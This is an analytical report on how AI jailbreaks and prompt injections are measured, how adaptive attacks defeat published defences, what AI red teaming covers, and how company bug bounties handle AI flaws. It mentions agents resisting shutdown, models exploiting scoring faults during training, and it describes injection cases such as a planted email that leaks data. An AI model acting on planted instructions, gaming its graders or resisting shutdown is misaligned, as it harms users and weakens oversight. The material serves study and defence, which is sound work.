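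The same disagreement appears in the programs researchers use to count jailbreaks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six widely used evaluators and found that they rely on different definitions of success. *JailMeter* (2026) gives the example of JailbreakRadar, an evaluator that tends to count any compliant reply as a success, whether or not the content fulfils the request. It caught 98.63% of the successful jailbreaks in a test set, but only 29.09% of the replies it flagged were successes by the test's standard. Someone who cares only about whether the model refused might count many of the other 71% as successes too. A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes all compliant replies or only those that fulfil the request.

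In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando objects to how much effort researchers put into raising such rates. He compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for higher scores, and wants them to look for new security vulnerabilities instead. His complaint is compatible with the security view, because once someone has shown that a guardrail fails, repeated demonstrations add little.

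### Defences that pass fixed tests

Testing a defence against a fixed list of known attacks can make it look stronger than it is. In an adaptive test, the attacker observes how the defence responds and revises the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive tests on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used programs that proposed inputs, scored the results and tried again, and they also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

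Two of the defences add instructions or markers meant to keep the model on the user's task. The fixed attacks in a standard test succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a separate model that screens for injected instructions, did better, but the adaptive search still succeeded 71% of the time. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

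Nasr and colleagues think fixed tests mislead because they contain few examples and developers tend to fit their defences to those examples. In many other machine learning tasks, a system that has learned the familiar cases is still useful because most new cases resemble them, but an attacker will look for a case that doesn't.

The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power, chose the attack most likely to work against each defence, and in some tests let the attacker see a detector's confidence score. These choices are reasonable for finding the worst case, but the results don't estimate how often attacks succeed in practice, so a company that wants to predict how many customers will suffer an attack needs other evidence. The researchers still think detectors are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

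Studies from 2026 found similar gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The defences that did best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against MetaSecAlign, but with different attacks and a different set-up. An adaptive test covers only the attacks that one team came up with, so the true worst case may be worse.

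*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups by a program that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent, that result would still be compatible with a true leak rate as high as about one in 5,000, at 95% confidence. The filter's task was probably easier than most, since code can search for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise dangerous advice.

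Filters that use AI have also improved. Anthropic has described a system that screens all traffic with a check of the model's internal activity that takes little compute, then sends suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. The company reported its lowest rate of successful attacks so far, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak at the time. Even so, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

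Any worst-case result also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) specifies that, for agents that browse the web, the attacker can change a pop-up and the look of pages they control, but not the user's task, the agent's weights or the defence. Passing this test therefore shows nothing about how a defence would perform against an attacker who can do more.

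### Misalignment without an attacker

A misaligned model fits neither set of assumptions well. Qi and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, classify misalignment as a safety issue. Their example is an agent that learns to stop its operators from switching it off. They called such risks speculative and futuristic in 2024, before agents went rogue at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Training can turn a rare fault into a common one. This limits the obvious test for misalignment as a safety problem, which is to measure how often it occurs. Suppose the program that scores a model during training wrongly gives full marks to one strategy in a million. A model that tries ten strategies at random has about a one in 100,000 chance of finding such a strategy. A training run that tries ten million will find about ten, and because they score well, training makes the model more likely to use them again. The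 resulting model exploits the fault regularly, much as an attacker would.

Treating the model as an attacker also has problems. Unlike an outsider who wants a password, a misaligned model already has legitimate access, and its developer may not know what goal it is pursuing. The model may also do useful work most of the time. A designer who assumed it would do the worst its access allowed would have to remove most of what makes it useful.

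Safety researchers would mainly try to change the training. Lin and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback and "constitutional AI", in which developers train a model to follow written principles. If this works, the model won't look for gaps. But developers can only train against misbehaviour they recognise. Nasr and colleagues broke several defences that used training on known attacks, and training on known misbehaviour could also fail to generalise. Nasr and colleagues also warn that automated graders can be manipulated. If a grader misses a violation, training may reward it.

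The security approach is to restrict what the model can reach and monitor what it does. This can limit the damage even if nobody understands the model's aims, but it leaves those aims unchanged, and the developer has to anticipate the routes the model might take. A model can also cause harm without forbidden access. Meta's agent did so in March 2026 by posting bad advice, which a monitor looking for intrusions would probably have recorded as an ordinary forum post. Requiring a person to approve each post might have prevented the harm, but only if that person had noticed that the advice was wrong.

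Combining training with access limits is better than relying on either, but it is easy to overestimate the benefit. Suppose each measure alone would stop 90% of harmful actions. If the two fail independently, only 1% of harmful actions get through. A model that searches for gaps could get many more through, because it would concentrate on actions that both measures miss. Developers who test each measure separately could miss those actions too, so they also need to test the model with all its restrictions in place and search for ways through.

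## What should red teaming cover?

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail. Armies and computer security engineers used the term long before AI developers did, usually for a larger exercise. A security red team may spend weeks trying to break into a company, while an AI red teamer may spend an hour trying to get a chatbot to write something racist. How broadly a developer defines the term affects whom it hires, what they test, which results count and who has to fix the problems.

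### From war games to chatbots

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game called *Kriegsspiel*, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to this game. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US military also trained officers to challenge their own side's assumptions, which counts as red teaming even when nobody plays an enemy.

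In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams that imitated attackers to find weaknesses in classified computer systems. Today a security red team attacks a whole organisation. It may send staff fake emails, try to get into the building and exploit software flaws, partly to find out whether anyone notices. In a penetration test, which is narrower, testers look for exploitable weaknesses in a particular target. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 26 people who had worked on or taken part in AI red teaming. One of them, a security practitioner, said "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models", but to tell people that they needed a risk assessment.

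Microsoft created an AI red team in 2018. The team first tested for ordinary security flaws and attacks that fool machine learning models, and later also for offensive and false output. In 2022 Google DeepMind used a language model to write test prompts that exposed bad behaviour, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies, letting them judge what was harmful. In both cases, the testers succeeded if the target model wrote something it shouldn't, and they didn't have to break into a system.

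### What the official definitions cover

NIST, the US standards agency, lists red team exercises among its security controls. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the exercises should "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems". That wording requires both an adversary and an organisation to attack.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI kept red teaming's adversarial methods but aimed them at an AI system rather than an organisation. It defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The word "flaws" covers failures that no attacker exploits, and the order's examples include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the definition leaves open which risks a red team can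 catch, who should take part and what should happen to the results.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Majumdar and colleagues used nearly the same definition later that year. The *CAISI Research Blog*, from NIST's AI centre, refers to "AI security red-teaming competitions". The addition of "security" suggests that "red-teaming" alone no longer implies it.

In 2024 Spring and Bawa, two officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, proposed a definition of red teaming that doesn't mention adversaries. *AI Red Teaming* calls the practice "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". Taken literally, "third-party" rules out a developer's own red team, although developers ran five of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. A footnote gives NIST's definition of safety, which covers danger to life, health, property and the environment. Many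 racist replies would fall outside that definition of safety, so CISA's definition of red teaming may be narrower than the order's, even though it sounds broader.

Spring and Bawa wanted to place AI red teaming within ordinary software testing. They argued that AI doesn't need its own methods just because it poses safety risks and behaves unpredictably, since older software did too. In 1986, for example, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 killed several patients because its software could carry out operations in the wrong order, a kind of error that is hard to reproduce. This is a good argument against building a second testing bureaucracy. It helps less with deciding what to test, because software testers check a program against its requirements, and few developers have written down everything a chatbot should and shouldn't do.

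According to Singh and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the Act's category for the models it regulates most strictly) to disclose what measures they have in place for "adversarial testing". Singh and colleagues treat this as a requirement to red team, but they warn that some people use "adversarial" to mean imitating a malicious person, while others mean any test under extreme or unexpected conditions, including tests for bias and factual errors. A developer that tests only for jailbreaks could therefore use the same term as one that tests for much more.

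Practitioners haven't settled what red teaming should cover either. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a workshop whose participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods but acknowledged that nobody had established best practices for it.

### What hackers found at DEF CON

The largest public test took place in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, with support from the White House. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) described it as the first public event of its kind. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models on 21 topics in more than 17,000 conversations, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The topics ranged from hacking to misinformation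 and human rights.

ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports the results of a contest in which contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. Judges accepted 76% of the submissions that tried to show faulty maths, 61% of those on false geography and 45% of those on false legal information. Only 20% of attempts to make a chatbot excuse human rights violations succeeded, but more than half of the attempts to extract a hidden credit card number or gain administrator permissions worked.

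The well-known trick of telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 tries. Contestants did better by building a false claim into a question. One asked how Qatar's position as the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot wrote about Qatar's large reserves of iron ore, though Qatar is not a significant producer. An ordinary user could easily ask such a question by mistake. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe.

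The percentages aren't error rates, because contestants chose what to submit and made only about one submission for every six conversations. The dataset also doesn't identify the vendor behind each reply. Some vendors supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with extra safety layers around it. A successful attack may therefore reveal a weakness in a product people use, or only show how a research model behaves.

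The organisers changed the rules for DEF CON 32 in 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the new event as less flashy and more procedural, with less interest in one-off prompts. *To Err is AI* (2024), by McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, who helped run the event, reports that 495 participants filed 200 "flaw reports" on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. To win money, a participant had to show that the model violated its own documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims no model could meet. Judges asked whether the flaw was important, supported by the evidence and contrary to the documentation.

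Most participants attacked the guardrails anyway. One security engineer kept submitting single prompts that produced harmful replies. The judges rejected them because a model's answers vary, so one bad reply may be a fluke. They then introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. They received so many jailbreaks that they stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. The engineer was annoyed, but learned to show general patterns and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues put the total payout at $7,400, while DEF CON's later *Hackers' Almanack* puts it at $7,850.

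The contest borrowed its format from security, but the judges wanted to know how general the model's failures were, as a safety engineer would. The security engineer's first reports might well have counted as findings at DEF CON 31, where contestants looked for individual bad replies.

### How much the practice varies

Feffer and colleagues compared six publicly described exercises, which covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the models at DEF CON 31. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers elsewhere had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Testers with little time tended to return to topics where harmful replies came easily, so harder topics may have gone untested. Testers in every exercise found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but no developer decided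 against releasing a model. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of what went wrong.

Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk studied. Of these, 69 covered only "dissentive" risks, meaning that people disagree about how to define them or how dangerous they are, as with hate speech or bomb instructions. Another 19 covered only "consentive" risks, which they think everyone would reject, such as leaking private data. Fourteen covered both kinds and two covered neither. They think researchers spend too much effort on output that may be acceptable in some contexts.

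That criticism depends on a rather loose distinction. They class phishing material as unacceptable in any situation, yet a company might want a fake phishing email to train its staff. They also searched for "jailbreak", not just "red-teaming", so some of the variety they found comes from their choice of search terms. The six exercises are better evidence of inconsistency, although companies may do more in private than they disclose.

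Microsoft's red team has a broad scope. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team worked mainly on application security in 2021 and has increasingly tested for harmful content since. For each test, the team records the system, the person it is imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The person can be a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm.

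In one of the team's examples, a scammer emails a prompt injection to someone whose AI assistant summarises their messages, and the assistant shows them a malicious link. In another, the testers played users in distress to see whether a chatbot's replies might make the distress worse. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone has worked to provoke it. A team that only imitated attackers would miss harm to distressed users and harm triggered by accident.

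Two of the Microsoft team's cases show how a finding about harm can differ from a finding about an attack. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team asked for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying gender, generated 50 images per prompt and labelled them by hand. Somebody then had to decide how much imbalance was acceptable. In a video-processing product, by contrast, the team found an outdated component that could let an attacker use a malicious video file to reach internal resources. They could reproduce and explain the flaw, and the remedy was obvious. The account was written by Microsoft's own staff and describes only five cases in detail, so it is more useful for understanding the method than for judging how well it works.

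### Who does the testing, and what they miss

Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of respondents from leading AI labs agreed that labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. But outsiders and employees may miss the same problems. Majumdar and colleagues conclude from earlier research that most testing is in English, that few AI experts treat insiders as a threat, and that most employees who red team know little about law, history or linguistics. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that nobody knows how to red-team for normal users.

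The language used in testing may matter a great deal. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. Bullwinkel and colleagues cautioned that this might not hold for languages with less training data. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, suggests they were right to be careful. It compares attempts to extract protected information in English and in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Extracting the information took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, but in Khmer the AI revealed it immediately when someone asked whether it knew any special words. This is only one comparison, but a red team that tested only in English would have reported a fairly strong defence.

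The same regulator had earlier used the term "safety red teaming" for a different kind of test. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes testers from nine Asia-Pacific countries, joined by more than 300 people online, who looked for cultural stereotypes in everyday use of four models. In 2026 the focus moved to leaked data, which most security engineers would call a confidentiality problem.

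Majumdar and colleagues think the largest gap in red teaming comes before there is a model to test. They want red teams to examine a project from its first proposal to its retirement, starting with whether it needs AI at all. This is close to the military practice of challenging a plan, and it would catch mistakes that prompting a model can't reveal. Managers would also have to let a red team question a product before committing to it.

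### Has the term stretched too far?

Many security practitioners think AI developers use the term "red teaming" too broadly. Sven Cattell, who ran the DEF CON exercises, contributed to a chapter of the *Hackers' Almanack* titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", where he wrote that developers who "red team" a model mostly just evaluate it by running tests and reporting the results. In his view, evaluations probe for known problems, whereas a red team looks for unknown ones. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a talk in which he said that neither trying to stop chatbots saying bad things nor testing them for bias is really red teaming. He classed the first as brand safety work and the second as safety assessment.

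*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) offers a compromise, treating AI red teaming as a specialised descendant of security red teaming. Traditional security teams mainly consider harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation, and the paper argues that they should learn about harms to users as well. Singh and colleagues go further and deny that security engineers own the term, since its roots include war games and the Catholic Church's devil's advocates. They may be right about the history, but it doesn't show that a test is any good. Microsoft's experience is a better defence of prompting. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, hand-written prompts often worked as well as sophisticated methods, and that real attackers prefer simple techniques. A tester who types prompts can therefore imitate an attacker quite realistically, provided the prompts aim at something an attacker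 would want.

Companies such as Microsoft have one team test for both attacks and harms because both can involve the same product and the same techniques. A jailbreak may produce abuse in one product and help a scammer in another. Feffer and colleagues worry that an in-house team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to sell the product, while outsiders might recommend it but can't enforce it. They suggest teams that include both insiders and outsiders, with rules for disclosing what the testers recommended and what the company did. These changes would help whether a team looked for attacks, harms or both, so they aren't a reason to test for attacks and harms in separate teams.

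Other researchers want the scope to be wider still. Singh and colleagues want people affected by AI systems to help decide what counts as harm, and to have a say while developers are still building a system. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) proposes public red teaming and describes its main aim as covering a system's entire "harm surface", whereas an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* objects that attention to hypothetical worst cases can overshadow harms that are already happening.

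Public testing is difficult partly because people disagree about what counts as harm. The judges at DEF CON 32 had to rule on output that might be illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. Advocates of public testing can fairly answer that a developer's staff would face the same disagreement and settle it without asking anyone else. Crowds' tendency to choose easy targets seems a more serious problem. Feffer and colleagues suggest giving a crowd more time and pairing it with experts, a combination they didn't find in any of the six cases they studied.

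Safety engineers object that people expect too much of red teaming, whatever its scope. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a wider argument about borrowed terms, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) say that no red team can establish that a system is safe. A safety claim needs a specific use and a limit on acceptable risk, and AI red teams usually work without either. Khlaaf and Myers West think "stress testing" would be a more accurate name.

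Some arithmetic supports them. At the strictest of the industrial safety levels they describe, a system may fail on no more than 0.01% of the occasions when somebody needs it. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, a developer would need *n* independent tests without a single failure, where

(1 − 0.0001)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05.

That makes *n* about 30,000. The tests would also have to be a random sample of real use, and red teamers' prompts aren't.

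Few red teamers would dispute this. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, and Feffer and colleagues want red teaming to be one method among several. A red team can still disprove a claim of safety, for example by getting a model to reveal a password that its developer says it never reveals. The objection applies most strongly to companies and governments that cite red teaming as reassurance, a practice that Feffer and colleagues say "verges on security theater".

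### What the scope decides

Suppose a company wants a red team to test an assistant that summarises its employees' email. The table uses invented findings to show how the job might change with the scope.

| Scope | Who does the work | What they test | A possible finding | Who has to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security red team | Professional hackers | The whole company, including its staff and alarms | A planted email got passwords out, and nobody noticed | The company's security team |
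| Attacks and harms together | Security engineers and subject experts | The assistant with its filters and mailbox access | The assistant shows a scammer's link, or mishandles a message from a distressed employee | The product team |
| Public exercise | Volunteers, including likely users | Often just the model, through a chat window | Summaries are often wrong in Khmer | The model's developer, if it accepts the report |
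| Safety assessment | Safety engineers | The assistant in one defined use, such as a hospital | It omits urgent messages more often than the agreed limit | Whoever needs approval to use it |

Testing a model and testing a product can give different results even with the same prompts. At DEF CON 32, the organisers paired OLMo with WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests and replies. When WildGuard detected one, the set-up prompted OLMo to try again with added instructions to refuse, instead of blocking the reply. This made jailbreaks easier, and the participants didn't know about it. Someone who blamed the language model for every harmful answer would have sent some reports to the wrong people.

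A red team also can't necessarily fix the problems it finds. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to deal with them. For the video product, the product team updated the outdated component and isolated it from the network. Updating a component won't remove gender bias from an image generator, so a red team with a broad scope will probably hand over more problems that stay unfixed.

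Outside testers have even less control over whether developers fix the weaknesses they report. Feffer and colleagues found that most reported weaknesses persisted. One exception was an attack that made ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data. The researchers told OpenAI about it and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work only after the paper came out. It also changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks, so anyone checking the fix would have to violate those terms.

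## Which flaw reports are accepted, paid for and legally protected?

When someone outside a company finds a flaw in its AI system, where they report it usually depends on whether the company regards the flaw as a security issue. Most large companies have an established procedure for reporting security vulnerabilities, often with a reward and a promise not to sue, but they may offer only a feedback button for other flaws.

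### How companies handle an ordinary security flaw

A researcher who finds a vulnerability in ordinary software normally reports it to the owner privately. The owner's staff triage the report, which means they check that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is and pass it to engineers who can fix it. Many companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for such reports. The flaw may also get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that security teams use. After the owner releases a fix, the researcher can publish the details. If the owner does nothing, the researcher may publish anyway after a deadline, commonly 90 days, which gives the owner a reason to hurry.

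Anthropic's example of a jailbreak that lost its severity involves Log4Shell, a software flaw with the identifier CVE-2021-44228. A company could look up that identifier to see which versions of the software had the flaw, then install a corrected one.

Model behaviour fits this procedure badly. A developer cannot fix a jailbreak, or tricks like those that fooled Meta's support chatbot, by correcting a single line of code. The same prompt may work on one try and fail on the next, so the staff who triage a report may be unable to reproduce the flaw. A jailbreak written for one company's model may also work on several others, and the researcher then has to find and notify every developer. If people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot update all the copies.

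Some AI flaws do get CVE numbers. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Agent Security Risks* refers to several CVEs for prompt injections in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The best known is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which let an attacker extract a company's data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. EchoLeak suits the CVE list because it affected a named product and exposed confidential data. Microsoft could also close the route the data escaped through, even though it couldn't make the model immune to prompt injection.

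### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI launched a bug bounty in 2023 with rewards of up to $20,000, but asked researchers to report model safety problems through a separate form. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, OpenAI explained that these problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In a 2024 version of the rules, OpenAI still paid nothing for most model issues but extended its safe harbour to people who researched them. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

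In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for serious risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Many of these risks involve agents. One category covers prompt injections that make someone's agent leak private information or take a harmful action. Another covers OpenAI agents that take forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's own website, which could happen without an attacker.

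Most security engineers would consider prompt injection part of their field. OpenAI's treatment of accounts is also hard to derive from a definition. It directs reports about ways to evade a ban to its safety programme and reports about ways to use features or data without permission to its security programme, although both involve breaking its rules on purpose. Staff from the two programmes triage the reports and may move them between programmes depending on "scope and ownership". The label on a report may therefore reflect which team looks after the affected part of the product more than the kind of failure.

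The choice of programme can affect the reward. When OpenAI's safety programme started, its maximum reward was $7,500, while the security programme's was $100,000, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. OpenAI has since raised its security rewards. Critical vulnerabilities in core products such as ChatGPT now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and exceptional ones up to $100,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). These maximums don't show what a typical finder receives, but they give researchers a reason to present a borderline flaw as a security vulnerability.

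Prompt injections have to work at least 50% of the time to qualify for the safety programme. The rule helps staff reproduce reports and avoid investigating flukes, but it is a rather crude measure of danger. An injection that works one time in ten would not qualify, but an attacker who emailed it to the users of 1,000 similar assistants could expect to hijack about 100 of the assistants.

A small number of tries also makes the threshold unreliable. Suppose an injection works 40% of the time and a staff member tries it ten times. It has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, so a report that should fail may well pass. An injection that works 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of tries.

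General jailbreaks remain outside the programme. OpenAI's examples are harmless ones, in which a model uses rude language or returns information anyone could find with a search engine. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The requirement for a discrete fix is close to the reason OpenAI gave in 2023 for excluding model safety altogether. It now pays for reports of more kinds of harm, but it still prefers flaws that somebody can fix.

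### Why some jailbreaks are worth $50,000

OpenAI and Anthropic make a large exception for biology. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, in this case a single prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. The first team to do it with several prompts would win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but cut the questions to five and required that the prompt not set off OpenAI's moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made this a continuing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Since 28 July, the only model it has named as in scope is GPT-5.6.

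Anthropic's rewards have risen too. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in fields such as chemical and biological weapons. The maximum rose to $25,000 in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now lists a maximum of $35,000. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions and pays more if the jailbroken model's answers are detailed and accurate.

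A fixed list of questions makes these jailbreaks much easier to triage, because staff can paste in the prompt and check the answers without debating whether the output is bad enough to count. But the underlying weakness is no easier to fix than in any other jailbreak. The companies pay because the possible harm is severe and because they have defined success in advance. OpenAI offers $50,000 for this kind of safety flaw, more than the $30,000 it offers, before bonuses, for most critical security vulnerabilities.

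Researchers who join these programmes give up the right to publish. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Participants in Anthropic's programme need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has resolved it. In its ordinary security bounty, by contrast, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only that they wait for its written confirmation.

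Secrecy makes sense for a prompt that could help someone make a biological weapon, and even a fixed jailbreak may give an attacker ideas for another jailbreak. But secrecy also means that other developers with the same weakness may never hear about it, and that users can't tell how often the safeguards have failed.

### The same flaw at four companies

Google explained its objections to paying for jailbreaks in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the user who wrote it, so its effect on other people is hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a bug, but there might be infinitely many jailbreaks, and it is hard to decide whether two of them are the same.

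In October 2025 Google replaced its earlier arrangements with a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues from the program and asks people to report them through each product's feedback function. Google does pay for attacks that change a victim's data or leak it without approval, so a prompt injection apparently qualifies if it has such an effect on someone else. *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives the example of a poisoned calendar event that could open a victim's smart shutters and turn off the lights.

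Google has also made the reward depend less on whether a report is labelled a security vulnerability or an "abuse risk". Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe an abuse risk as one that often comes with a useful feature, so Google has to limit the misuse rather than remove the feature. A single panel now considers both kinds of report and pays the highest amount that either reward table allows. Researchers therefore don't lose money by choosing the wrong one of these two labels for an AI flaw, although calling it a content problem still means no reward.

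Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $250 to $30,000. This program and the bounty for Microsoft's business version of Copilot both exclude prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Like Lin and colleagues, Microsoft counts some jailbreaks as prompt injections here. Researchers can report harmful content through the same portal by selecting "AI derived harm", but these reports don't normally earn a bounty.

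Microsoft also asks people to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. A person who gets Copilot to write something hateful might report it to Microsoft, learn that the weakness is in an OpenAI model, and find that OpenAI's programme excludes it too. Microsoft may also refuse to pay for a whole category of vulnerability while it investigates a broader fix. This avoids paying for duplicates, but it makes researchers less likely to keep looking for variants.

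Anthropic's security bounty covers the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and Anthropic asks people to email reports of those to a separate address. The rules don't mention prompt injection. An injection that made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, run a command without permission could probably count as a flaw in the code, whereas one that only changed the model's reply probably wouldn't.

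The table shows how each company's programme treats two reports. In the first, a planted email makes an assistant forward its user's private messages to a stranger. In the second, a user gets a chatbot to write hate speech.

| Company | The planted email | The hate speech jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty, if the attack works at least half the time. The maximum at launch was $7,500. | No reward under the general rules |
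| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program, as a leak of sensitive data. Up to $15,000 in a major product. | No reward. The user can send feedback from within the product. |
| Microsoft | Copilot bounty, because another user suffers. Up to $12,000 if staff class it as information disclosure. | No reward. The portal accepts it as "AI derived harm". |
| Anthropic | Security bounty if the attack exposes a flaw in Anthropic's code. Otherwise it may count as a model issue. | No reward. Anthropic takes the report by email. |

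The four companies agree about the jailbreak but mostly disagree about what to call the injection. OpenAI handles it as a safety issue and Microsoft as a security issue, but both may pay for it because it harms someone other than the attacker. For these two reports, whether there is a victim seems to predict payment better than the label does.

Researchers can also sell some jailbreaks to a third party. 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, covers models from several companies. It lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its weights. A jailbreak can therefore earn a researcher some money even without a specific victim, but not very much.

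### Reporting flaws that aren't vulnerabilities

Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed a separate procedure in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). They wanted developers to publish fuller documentation of what a model is for and how it should behave, so that researchers could report any departure from it as a flaw. An independent panel would settle disputes between researchers and developers. Cattell tested part of this idea in a 2024 DEF CON contest that paid people to show that a model violated its documentation.

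The panel would fix a weakness in bug bounties. Microsoft and Anthropic both reserve the right to decide at their "sole discretion" whether a report qualifies, so a researcher who disagrees has no one else to appeal to. The documentation is harder to get right, because a developer that promises very little in it leaves researchers with few flaws they can report.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a broader proposal that 34 authors made that year. Longpre and Appel argue that many researchers either don't report the flaws they find or tell only one developer, although other companies' models have the same flaw. The proposal includes a standard report form, bounties for flaws as well as vulnerabilities, legal wording that developers can adopt to protect researchers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone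 it affects.

The centre is the most useful part of the proposal because a researcher can't easily find out which models share a flaw or whom to contact at each company. But telling more companies about a working jailbreak before they have a defence makes a leak more likely, so the centre would need rules about which reports to send immediately and which to hold back.

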